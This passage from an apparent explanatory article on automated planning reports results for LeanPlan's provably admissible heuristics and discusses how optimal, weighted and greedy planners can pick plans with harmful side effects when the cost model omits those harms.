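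$$h = 2W + R + F$$

A waiting passenger has to board and leave, a passenger on board only has to leave, and each floor needs a separate move. No action lowers $h$ by more than 1, and $h$ is 0 at the goal, so at least $h$ actions remain.

LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. On 270 problems from new domains, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. Writing and proving a heuristic cost about 17 dollars per domain.

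Finding shortest plans remains much harder than finding any plan. Of the 90 blocks-world problems, LeanPlan solved 20, while greedy search with DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 66. The greedy search had 30 minutes per problem and LeanPlan had five, but the greedy planner was written in Python and slow.

### Less search does not mean a more cautious plan

A classical planner has no reason to make success more certain, because its model contains no chance of failure. A, C and E all reach the goal if the model treats the most likely delivery as certain, so E loses the advantage it had under a step utility.

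The planner may still choose E, depending on how its designer describes the actions. Suppose E, commandeering every supplier, is one action, while a standard or checked order requires getting a quote, signing a contract and paying. If every action has a cost of 1, E is the lowest-cost plan. Greedy search also finds E, because its single action reaches the goal, where the estimate is 0.

Now suppose the cost of each plan is its side-effect score. An optimal planner chooses the standard order, with a score of 3. Weighted A* with $w=2$ and an admissible heuristic can return only a plan with a score of at most 6, so it chooses A or C. Greedy search, the satisficing planner, ignores the cost and can still return E, with a score of 90, which makes it the most dangerous of the three in this case. The factor $w$ limits damage roughly as a quantilizer's cap does, but only damage that the designer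 included in the cost.

Plans that are easy to find can also involve needless disruption. In the blocks world, Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini often took every stack apart and rebuilt the goal from scratch, even when parts of the existing stacks were usable. If every move carries a small risk of breaking a block, such a plan is riskier than the shortest one.

The optimal plan can be more harmful than a suboptimal one when the cost function omits a harm. If the corridors run through a laboratory where the robot's wheels would ruin an experiment, A* still returns that route because it is two minutes faster, while weighted A* happens to return the route through the yard.

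Search does detect irreversible effects that put the goal out of reach. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way path, collecting spanners that can each tighten only one nut. LeanPlan's heuristic for this domain rejects any state with too few usable spanners left. But if the worker broke a window on the way, the goal would still be reachable, so the heuristic would not reject the plan on that account. Pereira and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply only to the model, so a plan can be provably optimal and still be unsafe in the real system.

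A designer can rule out a known side effect by adding a condition to the goal. For example, the goal of having 10 parts could become having 10 parts without having commandeered any supplier. Every valid plan then avoids the side effect, whether the planner looks for an optimal plan or takes the first one it finds. The 2023 competition introduced goals with negative conditions of this kind.
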